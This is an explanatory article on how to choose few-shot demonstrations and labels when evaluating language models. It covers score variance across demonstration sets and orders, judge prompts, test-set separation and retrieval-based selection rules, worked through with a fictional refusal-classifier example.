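# Choosing few-shot demonstrations for AI evaluation and the reliability of model-supplied labels

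## What are demonstrations, and what do they do in an evaluation?

In the evaluation of large language models, a demonstration is a solved example (an input with its label or answer) that the evaluator places in the prompt before the test question. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to hundreds. Including demonstrations became common with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit into the prompt, typically 10 to 100. The paper used the term "few-shot" only for the last setting.

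Demonstrations now matter most for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, uses five demonstrations on most of its knowledge benchmarks. Chat models seem to need them less. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, instruction-tuned models gained little from four or eight demonstrations, while some base models gained ten points or more.

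Anyone who uses demonstrations has to choose where to get them and where to get their labels. Both choices can change the score, sometimes by a lot.

### The same question with and without demonstrations

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can tell whether a chatbot has refused a request. The label is R for a refusal and N for anything else. A zero-shot prompt could look like this:

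```
Did the chatbot refuse the request? Answer R (refusal) or N (not a refusal).

Text: Asked to forge a doctor's note, the chatbot wrote, "That isn't something I can do."
Label:
```

A few-shot prompt for the same question puts solved examples in between:

```
Did the chatbot refuse the request? Answer R (refusal) or N (not a refusal).

Text: Asked how to hot-wire a car, the chatbot wrote, "I can't help with that."
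Label: R

Text: Asked for a pancake recipe, the chatbot wrote, "Mix flour, milk and eggs."
Label: N

Text: Asked to forge a doctor's note, the chatbot wrote, "That isn't something I can do."
Label:
```

In both cases the model continues the text after the last "Label:". In the second case, it uses the demonstrations to do the task, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). This is called in-context learning. The demonstrations have an effect only while they are in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the weights on labelled examples, and the adjustment stays.

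Let x be the test input and C the set of possible labels, here R and N. A zero-shot classifier picks the label y in C with the highest P(y | x). A few-shot classifier with k demonstrations picks the y in C with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x). P is the same function in both formulas because the model is the same, but the second formula conditions on more text.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, so it is unclear whether "learning" is the right word.

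A demonstration can include reasoning as well as a label. In the few-shot template of *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), each demonstration has a question, a worked chain of reasoning and then the answer, and the test question ends with a request to think step by step.

### What a demonstration can convey

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separate four things that a set of demonstrations can convey. For the refusal task they come out as follows:

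- **The format.** A label follows each text, and it is a single capital letter with no explanation.
- **The label space.** The possible labels are R and N, with no "partly" or "unclear".
- **The distribution of inputs.** The texts are one-sentence accounts of what a chatbot did.
- **The input-label mapping.** This is the rule that makes one reply a refusal and another not.

An instruction can convey some of this, but it is often a poor way to specify format, which is why Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases. Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person would not know which columns to include. The mapping can also be hard to state. If a chatbot apologises at length and then does exactly what the user asked, the word "refusal" does not make clear whether that counts, but one labelled example of such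 a response might.

To find out which of the four a model uses, Min and colleagues disrupted them one at a time. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 percentage points in three of the four model set-ups they compared. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. Researchers disagree about how much the correctness of the labels matters. Both sets of figures come from two models from 2022 or earlier, the larger with 6 billion parameters against GPT-3's 175 billion, so they are of historical interest, but the four-way division is still useful.

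The format of demonstrations can affect current models, sometimes for the worse. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the next step in unusual medical cases, first with no demonstrations and then with five that gave only the answer. Accuracy fell from 55.2% to 51.1% for the open model Qwen3.6-27B and barely changed for GPT-5.6 sol (60.9% to 60.4%). It rose from 37.8% to 39.8% for HuatuoGPT-3-8B, a small medical model that is weak at following instructions. Their explanation is that answer-only demonstrations lead a reasoning model to produce short, under-reasoned output, whereas a weak model benefits from seeing what an answer should look like. They did not test demonstrations that include reasoning, so this remains a conjecture.

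This is plausible because the same pattern appears elsewhere. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three demonstrations with only the final answers made models worse at mathematics and science, while three demonstrations made most models better at question answering and summarisation. Yandex tested this more directly by varying the length of the worked reasoning in demonstrations for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Longer reasoning generally raised scores, though not equally for every model. Yandex uses no demonstrations for its hardest mathematics and programming benchmarks because, it says, they can limit how long the model reasons. "Format" therefore has to include the amount of reasoning before the answer, which is not obvious from the refusal prompt above.

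### Two prompts that can hold demonstrations

Many evaluations involve two models. The model under test is the one the evaluation is meant to measure, for its ability or behaviour. A second model, the judge, scores the answers when they are free text that no simple program can check. Either model's prompt can include demonstrations, which affect the answers when they are in the prompt of the model under test and affect which answers pass when they are in the judge's prompt.

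*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) separated these effects in an evaluation of video question answering. One small model answered the questions, and another, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a reference and accepted or rejected it. Demonstrations with multi-word answers appeared to push the answering model toward longer answers. This helped on the NExT-QA dataset, where reference answers are often phrases, but hurt on MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words.

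To isolate the judge's effect, Ahmad and colleagues then kept 200 answers per dataset fixed and changed only the judge's demonstrations. With two acceptances and two rejections among its four demonstrations, the judge accepted about 55% of the NExT-QA answers, close to the 56.5% accepted by human consensus. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86% of the same answers.

This finding comes from a single lopsided set of demonstrations, which also had a different mix of question types, and from a judge that is small by current standards. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which used newer judges including Claude Sonnet 5, reports an overall accuracy of 96.6% with a basic prompt, 96.8% with short in-context material and 96.0% with long in-context material. Although overall accuracy barely changed, the long version raised the number of errors on the less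 ambiguous part of the benchmark from 47 to 159. Still, a strong judge's results on a fairly clear task do not shift as much as Llama-3.1-8B's did.

A refusal classifier is the model under test when an evaluation measures how well it recognises refusals, but it is the judge when the evaluation measures how often a chatbot refuses. In the second case, the chatbot is the model under test.

### Pool, validation set and test set

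Demonstrations come from a pool of examples. The evaluator reports the score on the items in the test set. The evaluator often also has a validation set for trying out different prompts before choosing one.

Test items need to be separate from the demonstrations and from the items used to choose the prompt. If a test item also serves as a demonstration, its answer is in the prompt. If the evaluator picks the prompt that does best on the test items, the score will partly reflect a lucky fit to those items. Ben Shoham and colleagues therefore drew their demonstrations from a pool that they didn't use for evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends three disjoint sets when an evaluator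 adjusts prompts: two to five items for first explorations, about 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It lists failing to separate tuning data from the reported data among the most common and consequential mistakes.

A validation set also requires labels, which are easy to forget to count. If an evaluator used several hundred more labelled examples to choose the five demonstrations in a prompt, the result depends on all of them, even though it looks like a result from five. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) measured the difference this makes. Prompts chosen without any extra examples, for instance by cross-validation (testing each available example in turn with the others as demonstrations), scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt as judged on held-out data. The paper concluded that earlier work had overestimated what language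 models can do from a few examples.

### Best performance or fair comparison

The right demonstrations depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. One aim is to find out the most a model can do. The British government's AI Security Institute runs elicitation research, which searches for the conditions that bring out a model's abilities, to avoid underestimating capabilities relevant to risk. An evaluator who wants to find a model's upper limit has good reason to look for the demonstrations that work best for each model.

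The other aim is to compare models, and then it is natural to give every model the same demonstrations. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, gave 30 models the same few-shot prompts, but conceded that a model that did poorly with those prompts might do well with others. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, proposed a standard with five hand-picked demonstrations per task, drawn from the task's training set and with balanced labels, so that the five answers are not, say, four As and a B. They were responding to inconsistent published scores. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one source reported 60.2% for Llama 3 8B and another reported 78.6%. Both used 25 demonstrations, but only the second listed the answer options in the prompt. Fixing the demonstrations is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, so the standard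 also fixes the rest of the prompt.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring every model the same way. It says that how far to standardise the prompts depends on the evaluation's goal, because a prompt that works badly on a model gives little evidence of what that model could do. Its guide builds on draft practices that NIST, the American standards agency, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. As a compromise, Yandex picked demonstrations for standard reasoning benchmarks that gave strong results on several models and used them for all models.

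### Gold, human and model-supplied labels

A human label is one person's verdict. A gold label is the label an evaluation treats as correct, and it usually comes from several human labels and a method for settling disagreements. A model-supplied label comes from a model, and it is called self-supplied when that model is the one being tested.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of chatbot refusals, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 replies that 16 models gave to harmful requests. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently, then resolved their disagreements to produce the gold labels. The team put 25 other hand-coded examples into the prompt of a judge, GPT-5.5, as demonstrations. The judge matched 95 of the 100 gold labels on whether the reply had complied fully, partly or not at all. It then labelled all 3,200 replies, and the findings about the 16 chatbots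 are based on those model-supplied labels.

Demonstrations can also contain model-supplied labels. For *EffiReason-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o drafted the demonstrations, people checked them for clarity and correctness, and every model received the same ones.

Gold labels can be wrong, and for refusals it is not always clear what would make a label wrong. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, matched the human consensus on 96.3%, but this figure is not directly comparable because the consensus covers only the replies on which the annotators agreed. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 97% agreement on refusals and 79% on compliance, but only 49% on partial refusals. A scheme with two labels forces partial refusals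 into one or the other, so their gold labels are partly a convention.

### A pool of six replies

The following pool is fictional and small enough to work through by hand, and the model under test is a refusal classifier. The gold labels follow the convention used by Li and colleagues, which labels a reply by whether it delivers what the user asked for, even if its wording suggests otherwise. The fourth column gives the probability of R under the zero-shot prompt, and the model picks R when this is above 0.5.

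| Item | Text | Gold label | Probability of R | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asked how to hot-wire a car, the chatbot wrote, "I can't help with that." | R | 0.97 | R |
| B | Asked for a pancake recipe, the chatbot wrote, "Mix flour, milk and eggs." | N | 0.04 | N |
| C | Asked for a cruel limerick about a colleague, the chatbot wrote, "Shall we try a kind one?" | R | 0.55 | R |
| D | Asked how to contest a parking fine, the chatbot wrote, "Sorry, I can't give legal advice," and then explained every step. | N | 0.58 | R |
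| E | Asked how to pick a neighbour's lock, the chatbot wrote a short history of locks. | R | 0.08 | N |
| F | Asked to guess tomorrow's share price, the chatbot wrote, "Nobody can know, but I'd say $41." | N | 0.45 | N |

The model gets four of the six right, though C and F only narrowly, and misclassifies D and E. On D it is close to undecided, and the reply does contain the words of a refusal. On E it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.92, because nothing in the wording sounds like a refusal and you can only recognize it as one by comparing the reply with the request.

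## How much does the choice of demonstrations change a score?

Replacing one random set of demonstrations with another changes accuracy by two or three percentage points on average, at least on the small and mid-sized models that researchers have carefully tested. There is less evidence on the strongest models. Demonstrations change these models' scores little on ordinary tasks, so the choice of set probably matters little there, but demonstrations still improve their scores a lot on some tasks.

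### How evaluators have chosen demonstrations

The simplest convention is to use the same demonstrations every time. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, came with a fixed prompt of five demonstrations, and most evaluators have kept it. Gu and colleagues say that this has made MMLU results more reproducible than those on many other tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, evaluators differed even in the number of demonstrations: Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used ten and HELM used none.

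HELM, the benchmark suite Liang and colleagues built for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, samples any demonstrations it uses from the training data and puts the same set before every test question. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM ran three such sets on every question and averaged the scores. This repetition adds to the expense of evaluation, which came to $10,926 for one model, AI21's J1-Jumbo. *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) says HELM uses one set by default, and warns that an unlucky set would affect the scores of all the models.

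HELM's sampling also includes examples with rare labels, which purely random sampling often misses. If 5% of the replies in a pool are refusals, five random demonstrations will contain no refusal 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Even in the pool of six replies above, where the labels are evenly split, 6 of the 15 possible pairs contain only one label.

The balanced labels in OLMES avoid this problem. Gu and colleagues used only five demonstrations per task because more would have required extra computation and earlier analyses had found little benefit from them. The Allen Institute for AI, where they developed the standard, later used it to evaluate its OLMo 2 models.

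A fixed set of demonstrations makes a score easy to reproduce, but evaluators have to try several sets to find out what the score would have been with five other equally reasonable examples.

### How far scores move between draws

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tried ten sets of demonstrations on each task and put each set in ten different orders. They tested every combination on 500 questions, using 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5. Prompts for mathematics had eight demonstrations, and prompts for classification had two per label, for a total of 8 to 28.

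To isolate the effect of the set, they held the order fixed and took the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten sets. To isolate the effect of order, they held the set fixed and took the standard deviation across the ten orders. The averages over all models and tasks were 2.25 percentage points between sets and 1.97 points between orders. These are the results for some of the larger models, in percentage points:

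| Model | Standard deviation between sets | Standard deviation between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.55 | 1.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.93 | 2.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.62 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.98 | 2.34 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.25 points means the scores from two random sets of demonstrations differ by about 2.5 points on average, and the best and worst scores from ten sets differ by about 7. Differences this large can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

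Li and colleagues conclude that larger models' scores vary somewhat less between demonstration sets. This holds within the Qwen2.5 family, where the standard deviation fell from 2.45 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.55 at 7 billion. But Llama 3 8B varied about twice as much as the two smaller Llama models, and Gemma-3-27B varied more than Gemma-2-9B, so size is a poor guide to how much a particular model's scores will vary. The standard deviation differed less between tasks than one might expect, ranging from 2.06 points on MMLU to 3.08 on DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

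Older models were much less stable. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that GPT-3's accuracy could change by tens of percentage points when only the order of the demonstrations changed. The improvement since then may extend to the strongest current models, but Li and colleagues could not afford to test the full GPT-5 or any Claude model.

Scores still vary when a rule selects the demonstrations. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on extracting fields and values from noisy scanned forms, with three demonstrations in the prompt. Scores varied between different kinds of demonstrations, and also between sets sampled by the same rule. Because forms are long, some sets also left too little space for the form the model was supposed to read. Spreads can be larger when a judge scores the answers, and they reached 18 points between draws in a pipeline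 that a later section discusses.

### Why more test questions do not help

The error bar on a benchmark score usually reflects only the number of test questions. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, give the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, in which s is the score as a fraction and N the number of questions:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/N)

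For the 7-billion-parameter models they trained, this comes to about 8 points either way on COPA, which has 100 questions, and 0.7 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. The formula assumes that everything except the questions stays the same, so the small MMLU figure leaves out variation from any other source.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, works with a fuller formula that adds up several sources of variance. His prompt variants are different wordings of the instructions, but the same algebra applies to random draws of demonstrations. Suppose that the evaluator runs K draws on each of N questions and averages all the results. Leaving out the terms for judges and other settings, the variance of the average is:

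σ²(questions)/N + σ²(draws)/K + σ²(interaction)/(N × K)

The first term comes from which questions are in the test. The second comes from draws of demonstrations that raise or lower the score across the whole test. The third comes from draws that help on some questions and hurt on others. N is in the denominator of the first and third terms but not the second, so adding questions doesn't change the second term.

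Suppose the refusal classifier's demonstrations happen to bias it toward answering R. That bias will be present on every test question, however many there are. A longer test therefore measures the classifier's accuracy with those demonstrations more precisely, but it gives no information about its accuracy with other demonstrations.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the classifier has an accuracy of 80% and that its standard deviation between draws is 2.25 points, the average in *Order Matters*. With 500 questions and one draw, the questions contribute a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 points. Variances add, so the total is √(1.79² + 2.25²) = 2.87 points. The same calculation, which ignores the small interaction term, gives these standard errors in percentage points:

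| Test questions | 1 draw | 3 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.87 | 2.21 | 1.93 |
| 2,000 | 2.42 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| 14,042 | 2.28 | 1.34 | 0.79 |

In the first column, making the test 28 times as long reduces the error by only about a fifth, and no test length can reduce it below 2.25 points. With one draw and a test as long as MMLU, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of ±0.7 points, but accounting for the draw of demonstrations widens it to ±4.5. Averaging over draws reduces the error, as the other columns show, because demonstration sets that raise the score and sets that lower it partly cancel out.

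These figures probably overstate the problem a little. Li and colleagues measured the spread on 500 questions, so their 2.25 points include some of the interaction between demonstrations and questions, which shrinks on a longer test. Averaging over draws would also help less with a steadier model. If the standard deviation between draws were half a point, one draw on 2,000 questions would give a standard error of 1.02 points, nearly all of it from the questions. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find where the variance comes from before spending the budget.

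His experiments show the same pattern with prompt wordings. In simulations, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value less often as he added questions. On MMLU, the error of a design with a single wording stopped falling once it had used all the available questions, while a design that averaged over wordings reached roughly half that error. This happened even though the best and worst of the four wordings differed in accuracy by only 1.4 points (85.3% and 83.9%).

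Averaging over several draws doesn't have to take more model calls. Under the assumptions above, with a budget of 2,000 calls, one draw on 2,000 questions gives a standard error of 2.42 points, and four draws on the same 500 questions give 2.11. A fresh draw for each of the 2,000 questions reduces it to 0.9, because each draw then affects only one question.

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* proposes this last design in place of HELM's practice of running every set of demonstrations on every question. The paper tested the design on HELM's existing results, which included only three sets. Spreading these across the questions still gave more reliable comparisons between models than running all three on each question, and could cut computation by more than half without losing reliability. But the design needs a large pool of labelled examples, since draws from a small pool keep reusing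 the same ones.

All of this applies to the average score over draws of demonstrations. Reporting only the best of several draws gives a higher score and can bias a comparison between models, as a later section explains.

### Do strong models still need demonstrations?

If a model does just as well without demonstrations, an evaluator can leave them out and avoid the problem. This seems to have been possible for mathematics for some time. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and several other open models, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. Their demonstrations included worked reasoning.

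Much of the apparent benefit of eight demonstrations on GSM8K came from a scoring error. The prompt told models to put the final answer in a box (a piece of mathematical markup), but common evaluation software took the last number in the output as the answer. If a model boxed the correct answer, 18, and then added that this was the amount for each of 7 days, the software recorded 7. Models that had seen demonstrations lost fewer marks this way because they tended to copy the demonstrations and end with the answer. When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the number in the box, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than all the others.

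They checked this explanation by keeping the faulty scoring and replacing more and more of the demonstrations with meaningless text, starting with the questions, then the reasoning, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell as they did this, and it returned to the zero-shot level once everything was replaced. So the models were mostly learning how to finish an answer from the demonstrations.

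With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, including random choice. On the stronger models, nearly all the methods matched the zero-shot prompt or did worse, and the few improvements were tiny. Solutions written by stronger models made better demonstrations but only occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" barely lowered the largest model's score, which suggests that it made little use of them.

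This seems to conflict with *Order Matters*, where GSM8K scores varied across demonstration sets with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The results differ partly because Li and colleagues averaged over models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Format could also contribute, because a set that changes only how a model writes its answer still changes the score when the scoring is strict.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found a clearer drop in accuracy on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored at most 74.1% with demonstrations taken from the dataset and 83.8% with none. For a Qwen model, the figures were 83.4% and 88.6%. The gap remained whichever method the researchers used to extract the answer, so Cheng and colleagues' scoring error cannot explain it. One explanation is that the dataset's short solutions are worse than those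 the models write without demonstrations.

Classification gives a different picture. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing four demonstrations, both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives every label equal weight:

| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
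|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | +0.7 | +1.4 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Question types (TREC-QC) | +0.8 | +1.1 | −3.5 | +10.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Irony (SemEval-2018) | +0.8 | +3.2 | +16.6 | +12.1 |
| Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) | +1.0 | +2.9 | +10.3 | +10.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained about 1 to 3 points, while Qwen3-8B gained 10 or more in half of its comparisons. On news topics with direct answers, four demonstrations cut the gap between the two models from 9.6 points to 2.5. Most of GPT-5.2's gains are smaller than the typical difference between two draws in *Order Matters*, so any one of them is weak evidence on its own. All ten together are less likely to be luck, although they are not independent because each task appears twice.

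The only score that fell was Qwen3-8B's on question types. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model fitted the demonstrations too closely. Missing labels may also have contributed, since the task has six labels and four demonstrations must leave out at least two. But the model gained 10 points on the same task when it reasoned first, so missing labels cannot fully explain the loss.

Researchers have often advised against giving demonstrations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1, and recommended describing the problem and the desired output format instead. The fall in Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on unusual medical cases, described above, fits this advice. GPT-5.2's results do not, because it gained at least as much from demonstrations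 when it reasoned first as when it answered directly. Demonstrations may do harm when they lead a model to reason less, and help when they show where the boundary between two labels lies. This would reconcile the findings, but it is only a conjecture so far.

### Where the choice still matters

The choice of demonstrations still matters most for base models, small models, labels that depend on judgement, and unusual formats. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing prompts with and without demonstrations, rather than one set of demonstrations with another. But where demonstrations can move a score by 10 points, the choice of set could make a much larger difference than where they barely move it.

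For base models, the effect can decide whether an evaluation works at all. Yandex reports results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, both with one worked demonstration and with none. The figures are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt:

| Base model | One demonstration | None |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
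| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | close to 0 |

Three of the models are practically tied with one demonstration but up to 26 points apart without it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so badly on the zero-shot benchmarks that Yandex left it out of the comparison. The zero-shot run also used sampling settings with more randomness, so the demonstration may not account for the whole difference. Still, a near-zero score is very weak evidence of how well a model can program if it solves 38% of the problems with one demonstration.

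Smaller and older models also depend more on demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B all became clearly better at mathematics with demonstrations, even with the scoring corrected. They think the worked steps supply reasoning that these models cannot produce by themselves. Size alone does not predict which models benefit, though. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 models on very simple instructions, with no demonstrations and with three, and 12 did better with three. Within the Qwen family, the versions with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters benefited, but those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not.

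Changing the number of demonstrations can affect scores just as unpredictably. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), the average macro-F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.351 with no demonstrations, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved at each step, while Qwen3-8B did best with four. Llama 3.1 8B got worse with four demonstrations but did best with twelve, so an evaluator who tried only four would have concluded that demonstrations harm it.

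Triage labels also depend on judgement, like those for irony and sarcasm, where Qwen3-8B gained so much. With no demonstrations and no reasoning, the model's accuracy on sarcasm was 32%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model must have been choosing one label far too often. A few examples can correct this by showing how strong the signs of sarcasm must be for the label to apply. The refusal classifier has to learn a similar boundary for replies like item D, where the chatbot apologises and then explains every step.

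Unusual formats can make demonstrations useful even to very strong models. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed fruit names on a hidden grid and showed models a sequence of names produced by random steps between neighbouring fruits. A few pairs of fruits then illustrated a rule, such as moving two places to the right, and the model had to apply the rule to another fruit. Each demonstration was a complete puzzle with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy answers from the demonstrations.

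Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations for three Qwen3 base models on all five types of grid. GPT-6.1-Terra, a much stronger model, passed 80% with 32 demonstrations. Researchers could reconstruct the grid from the Qwen3 models' internal activity equally well with and without demonstrations, but removing the information about the grid hurt performance more when the prompt contained demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore seem to get a model to use a map it has already formed.

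Some of the Qwen3 models' improvement probably came from ruling out the other fruits to find the answer. Shuffling the sequence in the test puzzle hides the layout of the grid, but it lowered their accuracy only slightly. GPT-6.1-Terra had to answer with its reasoning switched off and in at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). It might need far fewer demonstrations, or none, if it could work the puzzle out first.

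## What rules are there for choosing demonstrations, and do they beat random choice?

Some selection rules beat random choice by a wide margin, mostly when the chosen examples supply something the model lacks, such as an unfamiliar query language or the names of 77 labels. On tasks the model can already do, or with dozens of demonstrations in the prompt, most rules do about as well as a random draw.

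The simplest rule is to let experts choose. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared random demonstrations with ones that clinicians helped pick, and GPT-4's scores on four sets of medical questions differed by at most one percentage point in either direction. Automatic rules have had more success. Some produce one set of demonstrations for the whole test. Others produce a new set for every question, which also changes what the score measures.

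### Retrieving the nearest examples

Nearest-neighbour retrieval picks the examples in the pool that most resemble the test question. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, proposed a version called KATE, which works as follows:

1. An encoder, a small language model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), converts every input in the pool. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.
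2. The same encoder converts the test question.
3. A program measures how close the question's vector is to each vector from the pool. It can use ordinary distance or cosine similarity, which compares only the vectors' directions.
4. The k closest examples go into the prompt with their labels, followed by the test question.

With 64 demonstrations, KATE raised GPT-3's accuracy on the factual questions of Natural Questions from 28.6% to 41.6%. On IMDB film reviews, it raised accuracy from 88.0% to 92.0% with three demonstrations from a different set of reviews. KATE's accuracy also depended on the encoder. On TriviaQA, a general-purpose encoder gave 57.5%, below the 59.2% for random choice, while one with extra training on sentence similarity gave 62.4%. A larger pool also helped KATE, since it is more likely to contain a demonstration close to the question, but it made little difference to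 random choice.

Retrieval still helps some models much newer than GPT-3. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which used language models to detect illicit promotion, retrieval by shared words and by meaning both beat random choice at almost every number of demonstrations. The advantage was larger when the task was to name the type of promotion than when it was to answer yes or no.

Retrieval depends on similarly worded problems having similar solutions. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which opaque strings replace the facts. Text similarity then carries no useful information, and retrieval does no better than random choice. The paper infers that retrieval works partly by steering the model toward inputs where its existing knowledge is useful.

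Choosing similar examples can also do worse than random choice. In *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024), a model based on Llama 2 7B scored 33.9% on a reading test with the most similar demonstrations and 35.6% with random ones. The model may have copied the answer from a similar question to a test question where it was wrong. A gap this small could also be due to chance.

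### Adding diversity

The examples nearest the test question often resemble each other too, so five of them may contain little more information than one. One remedy is to spread the demonstrations across the pool, regardless of the test question. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested a version in which an algorithm groups the pool's vectors into k clusters and picks the example closest to the centre of each. Every test question then gets the same k demonstrations.

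Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, combined similarity and diversity in one formula. The first demonstration is the example closest to the test input x. Let S be the set chosen so far. The next demonstration is the example e with the highest value of

α × sim(e, x) + (1 − α) × (1 − average sim between e and the members of S)

Here sim is cosine similarity, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the rule is plain nearest-neighbour retrieval. Xiao and colleagues mostly used α = 1/2.

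Suppose an evaluator wants two demonstrations from the pool of six replies for the question about forging a doctor's note. Item A, the plain refusal to explain hot-wiring, is the closest and comes first. With invented similarities, the other five items compare as follows at α = 1/2:

| Item | Gold label | Similarity to the test input | Similarity to A | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (pancakes) | N | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
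| C (limerick) | R | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| D (parking fine) | N | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.550 |
| E (lock) | R | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.450 |
| F (share price) | N | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.500 |

Choosing by similarity alone would add E, and the prompt would contain two refusals and no example of the other label. The combined rule chooses D. At α = 0, the rule would give no weight to similarity to the question and would choose the pancake recipe.

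Xiao and colleagues compared random choice, similarity and the combined rule with a third method, which first picks 100 examples that differ from each other and then takes the nearest of those. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B with four demonstrations, in percent:

| Task | Random | Similarity | Diverse 100, then similarity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
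| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Database queries (GeoQuery) | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| Reading (SQuAD) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |

Going from one demonstration to four added more than 20 points on GeoQuery when demonstrations were chosen by similarity or the combined rule. GeoQuery stands out because the model has to write queries for a particular database and can learn how only from the prompt. The same increase added less than 8 points on SQuAD, because one demonstration had already shown the model how to format an answer it could find by itself.

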